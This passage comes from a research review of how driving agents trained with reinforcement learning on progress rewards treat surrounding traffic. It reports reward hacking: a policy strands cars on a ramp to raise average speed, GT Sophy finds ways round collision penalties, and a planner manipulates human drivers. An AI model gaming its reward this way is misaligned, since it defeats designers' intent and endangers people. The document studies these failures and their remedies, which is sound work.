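The task also limits the agent to three target speeds, 20, 25 and 30 m/s. (In the opening example, it would hover around 22 m/s by switching between 20 and 25.) If the leader slows to 15 m/s, the ego vehicle can't match that speed and must change lanes or eventually run into it. Some cut-ins in highway-env may therefore come from the limited choice of speeds as well as from the reward.

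### Why caution about the leader doesn't protect the follower

If the gap ahead is too short, the ego vehicle has to brake to avoid a crash, but if the gap behind is too short, the follower has to brake. The agent therefore has to learn to prevent only front collisions, even though the penalty for a rear collision is the same.

Farama's argument could in principle apply to the vehicles behind the agent too. If followers sometimes looked away for two seconds, cutting in front of them would sometimes cause a crash, and the agent would learn to leave more room. But the simulated followers never look away. The Farama Foundation's code randomises its default drivers slightly by varying the exponent in the IDM formula between 3.5 and 4.5, but that exponent affects how a driver approaches its desired speed, not its reaction time or its response to a short gap. Every follower in the default scene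 therefore brakes promptly, and the agent can learn to rely on this.

Caution about the car ahead can even increase the danger to the car behind. Suppose an agent moves its 5 m long car into a 40 m gap between two others, leaving 35 m to divide between the space in front and the space behind. An agent that accounts only for the risk from the car ahead might leave 30 m in front and 5 m behind. The less predictable the car ahead is, the closer such an agent can be expected to get to the car behind.

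Once the ego vehicle has settled into a lane, a long gap ahead helps the car behind. If the leader suddenly drops from 25 to 15 m/s, an ego vehicle 10 m back has to brake at 5 m/s², while one 40 m back needs only 1.25 m/s², which gives the follower a gentler slowdown to react to. The agent gets no reward for this side effect.

Hard braking also endangers the vehicles behind on real roads. Rachum and colleagues mention a 2025 recall of 258 Zoox robotaxis for unexpected hard braking, after two collisions in which motorcyclists hit a robotaxi from behind. The recall shows that a car reacting strongly to what is in front of it can endanger the people behind, but it doesn't show that a reward for progress was to blame.

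### When does caution emerge?

The most encouraging evidence for simple rewards comes from *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020). They trained all the cars in a scene at once, on junctions, motorways and patches of road from nuScenes, a dataset of real driving. Each car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. It also lost a little for jerky control and for every moment it was still far from its goal. The reward had no terms for lanes, traffic lights or following distances.

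The cars learned to use all three. At a nuScenes junction, the car that arrived first also left first about 85% of the time. On a motorway, faster and slower cars sorted themselves into separate lanes. Near a crosswalk, most cars stayed more than 6 m from pedestrians and kept enough distance to stop.

Crowding and poor perception mattered most. Each car sensed its surroundings with a simulated laser scanner, which Pal and colleagues made less reliable by deleting a share of its beams at random. Cars ran fewer red lights when there were more cars on the road and when they saw less well. They kept to lanes more consistently with 25% or 50% of the beams missing, but learned poorly with 75% missing. A car with clear vision had less need to stop at red lights because it could often cross safely.

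This fits Farama's argument, since the agents were careful when they couldn't be sure what others would do. It also suggests that better sensors could make an agent less careful. An agent that can track every car exactly needs less room to avoid a crash, but the person in the next car still needs a second to react.

Pal and colleagues also compared the trained cars' following distances with those of human drivers in nuScenes. The trained cars kept a safe distance 98.45% of the time and the humans 99.56%, so the trained cars followed too closely about three and a half times as often.

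The rule itself is also lenient. It assumes that the leader keeps a constant speed and asks only whether the car behind could slow down to that speed in time:

safe distance = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × maximum braking)

Under this test, the safe distance between two cars at the same speed is zero, so a car 2 m behind its leader at 25 m/s would pass. The cut-in at the start of this section would also pass, because a follower able to brake at 8 m/s² needs only 4 m and has 12 m. The figure of 98.45% is therefore weak evidence about tailgating, which is dangerous because the leader does not keep a constant speed.

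Each car in the experiment followed a path fixed at the start of the drive. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that this ruled out lane changes, so the experiment couldn't produce the usual kind of cut-in.

The training also differed from the usual set-up in ways that encouraged considerate driving. One shared policy drove every car, both cars lost a point in a collision, and the stated aim was to maximise the sum of all the cars' returns. A car that made another brake delayed it in reaching its goal, which lowered the sum. In highway-env, the following car has no return for braking to reduce. Pal and colleagues' results are good evidence that road rules can emerge among cars that all learn together, but they only weakly support the claim that a single agent rewarded for its own speed will respect the drivers around it.

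### Discounting and short episodes

The calculations so far gave a point of reward the same value whenever it came, but most training discounts later rewards. The example in the Farama Foundation's *Getting Started* trains an agent on a smaller, faster motorway task with a discount factor of 0.8 and, by default, one decision per second. With these settings, a reward five seconds away has 33% of its full value, and one ten seconds away has 11%.

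Discounting, which gives later rewards and losses less weight, matters when the benefit comes before the danger, as in tailgating. Suppose the agent spends the first six seconds of a 30-second drive closing in on the vehicle ahead, and this leads to a crash in the eleventh second. Without discounting, it gains 0.8 points and loses 16. With a discount factor of 0.8, the gain is 0.49 and the loss is only 0.42, so at the start of the drive, closing in increases the agent's total discounted reward even if the crash is certain.

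An agent chooses a new action every second, so in practice it would drop back as the danger approached, if it saw the danger coming and still had time. Discounting is most harmful when the early choice is hard to undo or the danger arrives suddenly.

Discounting has less effect on the cut-in, where the possible crash is almost immediate. With the rescaled reward, the break-even risk stays at 10% whatever the discount factor. With the raw reward and ten steps left, a discount factor of 0.8 lowers the break-even risk from 40% to 28%, making the agent more careful, because most of the gain from speed comes later than the crash would.

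How quickly a discount factor shrinks future rewards depends on the length of a time step. Knox and colleagues list both for the ten papers they studied closely. One, by Liang and colleagues in 2018, used 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second, so rewards lost half their value in about 0.7 seconds. The penalty for a crash 1.5 seconds away, the TTC in the cut-in example, would count for only 21% of its full value. Another, by Huegle and colleagues in 2019, used 0.99 with two-second steps, so rewards took more than two minutes to lose half their value.

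Short episodes can have a similar effect. If the learning software treats the time limit as the end of the drive, an agent near the end loses little future reward by crashing. With 20 seconds remaining, moving closer to the car ahead was worthwhile if it added less than 5% to the crash risk, but with five seconds remaining the threshold is 20%. Highway-env reduces this problem by labelling timeouts differently from crashes, which lets the software estimate the reward the agent would have earned had the drive continued. The agent's default observation also omits the time, so it can't save its risky driving for the last few seconds.

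Longer episodes and less discounting make an agent give more weight to the later effects of its actions on its own reward. The follower's delay mostly has no such effect, because it spreads backwards through the traffic, away from the ego vehicle. Unless the road is a loop, that delay would not lower the ego vehicle's return even in an hour-long episode with no discounting.

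## What have progress-rewarded agents done to nearby traffic in experiments?

The calculations so far suggest that an agent rewarded for its own speed will take some care over the vehicle ahead and very little over the vehicle behind. Few experiments can test this, because most researchers record only what happens to the ego vehicle. The most useful exception is a simulation of cars joining a motorway.

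### Merging in front of faster traffic

In *RACE-SM*, Poots (2024) trained agents in the SUMO traffic simulator to merge from a ramp onto a two-lane motorway. The ramp runs alongside the motorway for its last 200 m, and the agent can merge almost anywhere along that stretch. Motorway traffic follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) at about 26 m/s. Most drivers in the right-hand lane make room for a merging car, but in the tests a quarter don't.

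The reward has one part for the ego vehicle and one for the two drivers it merges between. The ego vehicle's part rises with its speed but falls if it is going faster than its new leader. The neighbours' part rises with the size of the gap but falls if the ego vehicle merges away from the middle of the gap or is going slower than its new follower. A crash reduces the reward by 20 points.

Poots varied the weight of neighbours' outcomes in the reward and tested each agent on 100 merges in the same moderate traffic. The first agent in the table is egoistic, meaning its reward depends only on its own outcomes.

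| | Own outcomes only | Equal weight | Neighbours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicts | 9% | 2% | 7% |
| TTC to follower below 10 s | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| TTC to leader below 10 s | 0% | 3% | 9% |
| Badly placed in the gap | 19% | 6% | 36% |
| Average speed when merging | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 24.7 m/s |

The egoistic agent crashed once in 100 merges, close to the other agents' collision rate, but it had nine conflicts, against two for the equal-weight agent. Poots counts a conflict when at least one party brakes hard, and attributes the conflicts mainly to merging in front of faster cars at a bad point in the gap.

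The two TTC rows fit the earlier argument about leaders and followers. The egoistic reward depends on the leader's speed but not the follower's. That agent merged five times with a TTC to the follower below 10 s, but never with a TTC to the leader that low. The pattern reversed with the neighbours-only reward, which depends on the follower's speed but not the leader's.

Ten seconds is a high limit, though, compared with SUMO's default of 3 s for a conflict. The egoistic agent merged 4.6 m/s slower than the traffic on average, and at that speed difference any gap under 46 m gives a TTC below 10 s. Some of those five merges may therefore have been harmless.

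TTC also failed to reveal some conflicts. At least four of the egoistic agent's nine came in merges where neither TTC was below 10 s, perhaps because the gap was short but barely closing. Some of the hard braking may also reflect the IDM's tendency to overreact. In four of the neighbours-only agent's seven conflicts, the ego vehicle itself braked hard.

The egoistic agent merged 2.7 m/s slower than the equal-weight agent, although it could have gone faster. The cars entered the ramp at 13 m/s, and at the permitted acceleration of 3 m/s² they could have reached about 25 m/s after 75 m, where the merging lane begins.

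The reward weights probably explain the slow merging. Driving 1 m/s faster adds 1/13 of a point per step to the egoistic agent's reward. The neighbours' part of the reward subtracts 8/13 of a point for each 1 m/s by which the ego vehicle is slower than its follower. The equal-weight agent therefore gains about six times as much as the egoistic agent by speeding up to match the traffic.

The egoistic agent caused trouble for the follower but, unlike the ego vehicle in the lorry example, gained nothing by it. The experiment is decent evidence that such an agent neglects the follower, but it doesn't show that the agent benefits from doing so.

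A hundred merges is also a small sample. If the egoistic and equal-weight agents had the same true conflict rate, chance would produce a difference as large as nine against two about 6% of the time. The same goes for five against zero in the follower row. Chance would produce a difference as large as 19 against 6 in the placement row only about 1% of the time, but the neighbours-only agent did worst on placement even though its reward penalises merging off-centre. Poots reports one agent per setting, so some of these differences may come from luck in training.

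The paper's text and tables are also inconsistent about the equal-weight agent. The text swaps the two TTC rows, giving 3% for the follower and zero for the leader. The table above follows the paper's tables, which agree with each other. If the text were right, the follower comparison would be 5% against 3%, which is hardly a difference.

These conflicts happened in fairly light traffic, with cars in the right-hand lane an average of 4.4 s, or about 115 m, apart. Poots tested only the equal-weight agent in heavier traffic, where its conflict rate rose to 5%. The simulator takes over the agent's car once it has merged, so the figures don't include any delay that a slow merge causes to traffic further back.

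### An agent that could barely drive

The agent that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained for the first CARLA paper did more obvious damage. They compared it with a network that imitated recorded driving and a modular system, in which networks interpret the camera image and hand-written rules choose the path. The table covers trips with traffic and pedestrians, in the same town and weather as in training.

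| | Reinforcement learning | Imitation | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips completed in time | 7% | 83% | 77% |
| Distance per stray into the oncoming lane | 0.18 km | 33.4 km | 10.2 km |
| Distance per stray onto the sidewalk | 0.75 km | 12.9 km | 18.3 km |
| Distance per collision with a fixed object | 0.42 km | 5.38 km | 10.0 km |
| Distance per collision with a car | 0.58 km | 3.26 km | 16.4 km |
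| Distance per collision with a pedestrian | 17.8 km | 6.35 km | 18.9 km |

The reinforcement learning agent endangered other drivers mainly because it lacked skill, not because it was indifferent to them. It hit cars less often than it hit poles, buildings and other fixed objects, which it gained nothing by hitting. The agent had trained on about 12 days' worth of driving, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe as little by the standards of the field.

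In three of the four combinations of town and weather, the reinforcement learning agent hit pedestrians less often than either of the other systems did. This comparison probably rests on very few collisions. In one condition, the imitation network drove about 57 km. If the reinforcement learning agent drove a similar distance in the training town, its rate of one collision per 17.8 km would amount to about three collisions.

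None of these figures include near-misses. Dosovitskiy and colleagues logged a collision only on contact, and counted the car as straying only when more than 30% of it was over the line. CARLA's vehicles can detect and avoid each other, so an oncoming driver may often have braked in time, in which case the results would show only that the agent was in the wrong lane.

*Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) points out that the benchmark counts a trip as a success whatever the car hits on the way. The study added a stricter benchmark that counts collisions, but left pedestrians out of its own tests because of limitations in its version of CARLA.

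### A competition scored on speed

A more capable agent might do less damage by accident and more in pursuit of speed. DeepTraffic, an online competition that MIT researchers ran alongside a course on self-driving cars, could have tested this on a large scale, but its only score was the average speed of the agent's cars. Entrants adjusted the settings of a Q-learning agent on a seven-lane motorway where the other cars start at 65 mph. *DeepTraffic* (Fridman, Terwilliger and Jenik, 2018) reports 24,013 submissions, and the best entries averaged about 76 mph.

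Cars in the simulator cannot crash, because a built-in safety system slows them down and blocks dangerous lane changes. The system protects the front of a car much better than the back. To change lanes, a car needs one and a half car lengths (six simulator cells) clear ahead of it in the new lane, but only a quarter of a car length (one cell) behind.

Under the published formula, a car that gets too close to the one ahead slows to half that car's speed. Fridman and colleagues note that this can happen after lane changes. If an agent driving at 70 mph pulls in just ahead of another car, that car may suddenly slow to 35 mph, with no effect on the agent's score.

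The entries are also indirect evidence that the car behind matters little to an agent trying to go fast. Scores kept rising as agents saw further ahead, but the gains from seeing further behind soon levelled off beyond five cells, a little over one car length. An agent could therefore do well in the competition without seeing a car two lengths behind it.

Fridman and colleagues list the effect of greedy driving on overall traffic among their paper's topics, but none of their five main findings addresses it, and they report no results for the other cars. This was a missed opportunity, since they had thousands of agents trained for speed alone.

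### Racing against people

In the PlayStation game Gran Turismo, human opponents and referees noticed how an agent's driving affected others. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent, GT Sophy, which was rewarded mainly for progress along the track. In October 2021, it beat a team of four of the world's best players.

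Rewarding progress alone didn't make the agent race aggressively against its rivals. If the car in front was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it, which earned plenty of reward without risking a crash. To get it to overtake, Wurman and colleagues added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for falling back. The agent then earned reward whenever a rival lost ground to it, so its aggression isn't good evidence of what progress rewards do on their own.

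The agents raced some of the best drivers at the game's developer just over a week before their first event against top players, which was held in July 2021. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the agents rammed cars out of the way and blocked overtaking so aggressively that they would have been thrown out of a real event.

The team had been trying to penalise only collisions that were the agent's fault. It wrote several sets of rules to imitate the judgement of race stewards, but with each set the agent found a way to hit a rival without a penalty. In earlier tests, penalising every collision had made agents brake too cautiously around other cars. With a very large penalty, an agent pulled over, waited for everyone else to pass and then drove on alone.

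The final reward combined three penalties:

- a small one for any contact
- one for hitting a car from behind, which grew with the square of the speed difference, so a 20 km/h difference cost four times as much as a 10 km/h one
- on the fastest track, an extra one for collisions that the agent had probably caused

Wurman and colleagues then trained agents without some or all of these penalties and ran each in ten seven-lap races. These agents were notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsporting.

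With all the penalties in place, GT Sophy drove about as cleanly as its human opponents. In July, the agents received two collision infractions and a warning, and the human team received one infraction. In the October race with the most incidents, GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. These numbers are small, and some contact that is acceptable in racing would be a crash on a public road.

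How aggressively an agent drove also depended on the opponents it trained against. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers were too aggressive when they later raced GT Sophy. Agents trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and became uncompetitive.

Racing only against copies of itself also left the agent unprepared for human drivers, who may brake a fraction of a second earlier for a corner. An agent that doesn't expect this rear-ends them. Agents trained among highway-env's uniform drivers might be similarly unprepared.

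### When other drivers gain

In one experiment, self-interested agents seem to have benefited the drivers around them. In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) trained automated cars to choose lanes to maximise their own speed in traffic shared with human-driven vehicles. In various scenarios, the two groups sorted themselves in a way that let both travel faster than in fully mixed traffic.

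Following distances explain this. In the paper's example, automated cars keep shorter headways than human drivers, and headway may also depend on the kind of vehicle ahead. Suppose an automated car follows another automated car at 1.0 s but a human-driven one at 1.5 s. Ten automated cars scattered so that each follows a human-driven car take up 15 s of headway. If they form a single line, nine of them follow another automated car and the total falls to 10.5 s. At 25 m/s, that frees more than 110 m of road.

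Human drivers benefited even though the agents' reward didn't include other drivers, but the benefit was in speed. A human driver could go faster on average and still have to brake hard when an automated car changes lanes. The agents also controlled only lane changes, so they couldn't learn to tailgate. And the comparison is with the same vehicles in a more mixed arrangement, so it doesn't show whether human drivers would be better off with no automated cars at all.

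A progress reward that doesn't favor speed can also produce harmless driving. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) first tried a highway-env reward that gave points for every second of forward movement, at any speed. The agent learned to avoid collisions but drove more conservatively than they wanted.

Srinivasan and colleagues then gave a large reward for high speed, and the agent only accelerated until it crashed, usually early in the drive. After they reduced that reward, it survived longer but kept changing lanes whenever the lanes beside it were empty. A bonus for staying in the right-hand lane stopped this. They give no collision rates or figures for the surrounding cars, so their account doesn't show how much trouble each version caused.

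### Missing measurements

When Poots compared RACE-SM with four earlier merging models, collisions were the only measure they had in common, because effects on surrounding vehicles and conflict rates are "rarely reported or considered". Of the experiments in this section, only RACE-SM reports a time to collision for the vehicle behind the agent, and none reports how hard that vehicle braked.

In *Comprehensive Training and Evaluation on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving*, Dong, Datema and colleagues (2023) tested agents in several highway-env scenes. They recorded eight quantities, including speed, jerk, steering and collisions, but all eight describe the ego vehicle rather than the traffic around it. In the merging scene, one agent averaged 30.9 m/s and crashed in 50% of drives, and the other averaged 29.1 m/s and crashed in 40%. Those crash rates suggest that there were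 many near-misses in the drives without a crash, but the paper has no count of them.

The reward helps to explain the crashes. At 30.9 m/s, the agent earns up to 1.5 points per step, and it loses 10 points for a crash. The reported distances and running times imply about 15 steps per second, so the crash penalty is less than the agent can earn in half a second at that speed. A merge is also short, so the agent may miss little further reward if a crash ends it early.

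Newer work hasn't closed the gap. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) includes a standard agent of the kind in question, with a reward for speed and penalties related to collisions. Two of the study's four measures are that agent's average speed and how quickly it learns. Headway is a setting for the surrounding drivers, along with how often they break the speed limit and how likely they are to behave adversarially. The study therefore tests how the agent copes with aggressive drivers rather than how it affects them.

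*Efficient Tactical Decision Making for Trucks in Highway Traffic* (Pathare, 2026), a thesis, describes three rewards for a simulated truck. The first gives points for speed and penalizes near-collisions. The latest drops the near-collision penalty and defines safety as avoiding collisions and completing the trip. The truck can choose to follow the vehicle ahead at 1, 2 or 3 seconds, and at 25 m/s the shortest gap is 25 m. The latest reward gives all three gaps the same safety score unless the truck crashes or fails to finish.

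## Can an agent raise its score by holding other drivers up?

In most of the experiments so far, the agent gained little from the trouble it caused other drivers. Poots's egoistic agent merged too slowly for the cars behind and earned no extra reward for it. GT Sophy was an exception, because its reward rose when a nearby rival lost ground. Rewards written for ordinary traffic can create a similar incentive, including one that counts every driver's speed.

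### A car that stops on the ramp

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when a reward differs slightly from the designer's goal. One of their tasks is a motorway merge in the Flow simulator. Most cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and a learned policy sets the acceleration of the others. The policy observes the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly ahead and behind.

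The goal was short journeys with little acceleration, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Some trained policies merged their cars onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Others stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there, which kept the motorway clear and raised the average speed.

To see why this scores well, suppose there are 30 cars on the motorway at 25 m/s and three on the ramp. If the three merge, everyone slows to 20 m/s, so the average is 20 m/s. If the first car on the ramp stops, the two behind it have to stop as well, and the average is

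(30 × 25 + 3 × 0) ÷ 33 = 22.7 m/s

The policy scores higher by stopping. When it merges, all 33 drivers finish a 1 km trip in 50 s. When it stops, 30 of them finish in 40 s and the other three never arrive.

The average doesn't reflect this because a car's speed can't fall below zero. A stopped car lowers the average by the same amount in its tenth minute as in its first second, while its journey time keeps growing. In the example, the policy would score higher by merging once eight cars were stuck, since the average would then be 19.7 m/s. But a short ramp may not hold eight cars, and the average presumably leaves out any that can't get onto the ramp.

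Because the reward counted everyone's speed, the policy could score higher by stopping its car, even though this held up its own passengers and the people queuing behind them. If the reward had counted only the car's own speed, stopping would have earned nothing, and the car would have had to merge.

Holding cars on a ramp is sometimes justified. Ramp meters, the traffic lights that let cars onto a motorway one at a time, do it to keep traffic moving. In the example, the three drivers could each wait up to 110 s before the total journey time of all 33 drivers exceeded that of an immediate merge. A reward for short journeys would favour merging after that, but a reward for average speed puts no limit on the wait.

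### Faulty rewards and larger networks

Pan and colleagues sort faulty rewards into three types. A misweighted reward measures the right outcomes but gives them the wrong weights. An ontological fault replaces one measure with another, such as journey time with average speed. A reward with a scope fault measures too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds only on its motorways and pushes congestion onto local streets. They tested four faulty rewards in traffic.

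| Type | Fault | Effect on the intended goal as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Penalty for acceleration too small | No drop |
| Misweighting | Penalty for lane changes too small | Sudden drop |
| Ontological | Average speed instead of journey time | Sudden drop |
| Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Sudden drop |

For each reward, they trained networks whose parameter counts differed by a factor of 100 or more. With average speed as the reward, the smaller networks learned to merge and the larger ones learned to stop. It is unclear why only the larger ones learned to stop, since a small network could presumably learn such a simple manoeuvre too.

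Pan and colleagues classed 7 of 23 policies rewarded for average speed as problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by comparing their results with each other, and the team left out the ambiguous ones, so 7 of 23 is not a failure rate. The policy they chose as a trustworthy reference was a tiny network with one hidden layer of four units.

Network size is only a rough measure of ability, so they also kept the size fixed and let a traffic policy choose its acceleration more precisely. With this finer control, the policy earned about the same reward but did worse on the intended goal.

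A designer who watches only the reward won't notice the blocked ramp, because the reward goes up. Pan and colleagues tested three automatic detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They measured how often each detector rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. On the policies trained for average speed, the detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%.

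### Staying close to ordinary driving

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used the same task to define reward hacking, the usual name for scoring well in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Their definition compares the agent with a base policy, which here represents ordinary driving. An agent is reward hacking if two conditions hold:

1. Under the base policy, the reward is positively correlated with the true goal.
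2. The trained agent does worse on the true goal than the base policy does.

The first condition rules out rewards that were never a sensible stand-in for the goal. Average speed meets it, because jams in ordinary traffic lower speeds and lengthen journeys. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation on the same task, but they measured it on drives by the agents they were training. Average speed is a good guide to journey times only if nobody blocks the ramp.

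The remedy is to penalise the agent for ending up in situations that are rare under the base policy. The agent maximises

return from average speed − λ·√χ²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and χ² measures how far the agent's driving departs from the base policy. Each situation has a ratio, which is the share of time the agent spends in it divided by the base policy's share. χ² is the average of this ratio over the agent's driving, minus 1. The full version compares combinations of situations and actions.

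Suppose we divide driving into two situations, standing on the ramp and everything else, and ordinary drivers spend 0.1% of their time standing on the ramp. An agent that spends 0.2% of its time there has a √χ² of about 0.03, while one that spends half its time there has a √χ² of about 16. The penalty is therefore small for slight changes in behavior but very large for blocking the ramp.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that if λ is set by their formula and the agent's gain in reward exceeds the penalty, the agent must have improved on the true goal too.

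In the experiment, the base policy was a network trained to imitate IDM drivers. The scores below are for journey time and are given in thousands, and closer to zero is better. Each trained agent's score is the median of five training runs.

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Average speed, with a penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1.15 |
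| Average speed, with a penalty for unusual actions only | −1.29 |
| Trained directly on journey time | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the agent did about 25 times worse than the base policy. The exact ratio probably depends on how long the simulation runs, since a stuck driver's journey time grows until the simulation ends. With the full penalty, the agent's score was about half as far from zero as the base policy's. Penalising only unusual actions worked nearly as well here.

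The penalty has to be strong enough. With λ at 0.00001, the median score was still −54. At 0.00002 it was −1.35, but the results varied so much that at least one of the five runs must have gone badly wrong. The best setting was 0.00004.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best setting for each row by looking at journey times. A designer who can measure only average speed couldn't do this. Their formula for λ, however, requires only an estimate of the correlation between the reward and the goal. For this task, the formula gives a λ of at most 0.0002. At that value the median score was −1.85, still better than the base policy. The formula gives a λ below 0.00004 only if the correlation is above about 0.98.

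This method penalizes unusual driving, which isn't the same as harmful driving. Ordinary drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the penalty can rule that out. They cut in and tailgate much more often, so the penalty would probably do less to prevent either.

### Describing what drivers want

Researchers still use average speed as a goal. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) have language models propose the terms of a reward, then set the weights from preferences between imagined outcomes. They test the method on tasks from Pan and colleagues, and one of their two target rewards for traffic is the average speed of all vehicles.

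They had a language model describe each target as a careful client might. Under the description for average speed, cars driven by the learned policy should not make motorway drivers brake hard to let them in or leave other cars stuck, but they may "wait a moment on the ramp" if that prevents a jam. These requests are sensible, but the target reward has no term for braking and can't distinguish a short wait from a long one.

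Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then checked whether the generated rewards ranked 500 simulated drives in the same order as the target. A score of 1 means the order was identical. Given that description, the new method scored 0.95, and a language model asked directly for a reward scored 0.94. These scores mean that the generated rewards closely matched average speed, so they too can be high while a driver is stuck on the ramp. The researchers didn't train agents on the generated rewards, so the study doesn't show whether such agents would block the ramp.

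Their other traffic target squares the difference between each car's speed and a desired speed, so a stationary car counts heavily. In the example with 33 cars and a desired speed of 25 m/s, its speed term is 0.80 for merging and 0.70 for blocking the ramp. With only one car on the ramp, blocking scores higher than merging, at 0.82 to 0.80. An agent can therefore still raise this term by stranding one driver, even though squaring the differences penalizes it for stranding several.

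This target also penalises short headways, but only between a moving learned car and the vehicle ahead of it. A learned car incurs no headway penalty for standing on the ramp or for merging too close in front of another vehicle.

### Shutting out another car

On the motorway itself, an agent can hold up a driver by refusing to let them in. *PredictionNet* (Kamenev, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a network built at Nvidia to predict how traffic will move, and a reinforcement learning agent trained with it. In part of its training, the agent drove behind another car, and a car in the next lane would cut in if it detected a gap between the two.

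If the other car cuts in, the agent loses one point and the drive ends, just as if the agent had crashed. The agent learned to speed up and close the gap. Kamenev and colleagues counted a completed cut-in as a failure. By that measure, conventional adaptive cruise control failed 88% of the time, a network that imitated recorded driving 56%, and the reinforcement learning agent 2%.

Preventing a dangerous cut-in can improve safety, but dropping back to give the other car more room would have counted as a failure if that car then moved in. The imitation network's 56% suggests that the human drivers it learned from often let others in. Kamenev and colleagues give no figures for the car shut out. On a real road, its lane might be ending, and its driver might have to brake or stop. Egoistic cars that leave no gap for merging traffic put other drivers in the same position.

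Closing the gap also leaves the ego vehicle less room if the leader brakes. In a separate task where the leader did brake hard, the agent learned to slow down and never failed, while cruise control failed 100% of the time and the imitation network 60%. Since the two tasks reward opposite behavior, good results on each don't show that an agent could handle both dangers at once.

The paper describes ten test runs per policy, but ten drives can't produce rates of 88%, 56% or 2%, so each run may have included several drives. The team also used the prediction network in a real car for about 530 km, but the reinforcement learning agent drove only in simulation.

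### Planning on other people's reactions

An agent can also gain by changing what other drivers do. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a system designed to do this. It chooses its actions by predicting how a human driver will respond to each possible plan, rather than by following a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The predictions assume that the driver is also maximising a reward, which the researchers inferred from examples of human driving.

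In simplified form, the planner chooses the actions u that maximise

R(x, u, h(x, u))

where R is the car's own reward, x is the present situation and h(x, u) is the driver's predicted response. The response depends on u, so the planner can choose an action because of how the driver will react to it. It came up with several such manoeuvres without any rules telling it to:

- merging in front of a driver to slow them down, or to reach its own goal sooner
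- blocking two lanes so that a driver moves to a third
- reversing slightly at a junction so that the other driver goes first

In a lane-change example from Sadigh and colleagues, the planner merges behind a human-driven car if it treats the car as a moving obstacle, but merges ahead if it predicts that the driver will brake.

In the earlier cut-in from behind a lorry, a planner would stay behind the lorry if it predicted that the approaching car would hold its speed and crash into it, but would pull out if it predicted that the car would brake promptly.

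A reinforcement learning agent can reach the same conclusion without an explicit model of the driver, if followers in training always brake in time.

An account of this research in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes the car as optimising its own reward while being "mindful" of its influence on people. Here, "mindful" means that the car predicts this influence. Its planner can use the same prediction to make someone brake or to let them go first, so how considerate the car is depends on its reward.

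*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) found that planning around how people respond was more efficient than treating them as moving obstacles. The car also tested drivers to learn their driving style or how attentive they were, for instance by edging forward at a junction to find out whether it could go. This can prevent misunderstandings, but the other driver has to respond to a manoeuvre made partly to see what they will do.

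In the 2016 user study, the planner appeared to influence real people as intended, but people may not keep responding the same way. A driver who has braked for such cars several times may start speeding up to close the gap, and a merge that relies on the driver braking could then end in a crash.

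## Do comfort and near-miss penalties protect other road users?

Many driving rewards penalize jolting the passengers or getting dangerously close to another vehicle. How much these penalties help people outside the car depends mainly on which vehicle's distance they are based on. This is usually the vehicle ahead.

| Term | Typical formula | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | −0.5 × size of acceleration | Passengers, and a follower who is already behind |
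| Jerk | −jerk² ÷ 3600 | The same people |
| TTC to the leader | ln(TTC ÷ 7) when TTC is below 7 s | People in both cars, when the ego vehicle is closing in |
| Headway to the leader | Highest reward at about 1.3 s | People in both cars, when the ego vehicle would otherwise tailgate |
| Follower's headway | −0.5 × e^(−headway) | The follower |

### Following the car ahead

The jerk, TTC and headway formulas in the table come from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to follow cars recorded on a Californian motorway, and its reward was the sum of the three terms.

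The TTC term subtracts 0.7 points at 3.5 s and 1.5 points at 1.5 s, and the penalty grows without limit as TTC approaches zero. The jerk term is much weaker. It subtracts only 0.04 points for a jerk of 12 m/s³, which the follower experienced in the 12 m cut-in described earlier.

The headway term follows a curve that the researchers fitted to human drivers' headways. It discourages tailgating by adding 0.66 points at a headway of 1.3 s but only 0.07 at 0.5 s. It also discourages long gaps, because shorter ones let a road carry more traffic. The 1.8 s headway that the German authorities recommend earns 0.47 points, and a 3 s headway earns only 0.09.

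Zhu and colleagues then had the agent follow the same leaders as the human drivers, from the same starting positions. TTC fell below 5 s at some point in about 8% of the agent's drives and 35% of the human ones. The agent kept its headway between 1 and 2 s, while human headways ranged from 0 to 6 s. Its jerk stayed within 5 m/s³, compared with 10 m/s³ for the humans.

The agent was clearly less dangerous than human drivers when closing in on the car ahead. But it was given the exact gap and could react within a tenth of a second, and its reward penalised the same quantity that the test measured. The simulation had no car behind the agent, but a real driver there would probably have found it easier to follow than the human drivers, because its speed changed more smoothly.

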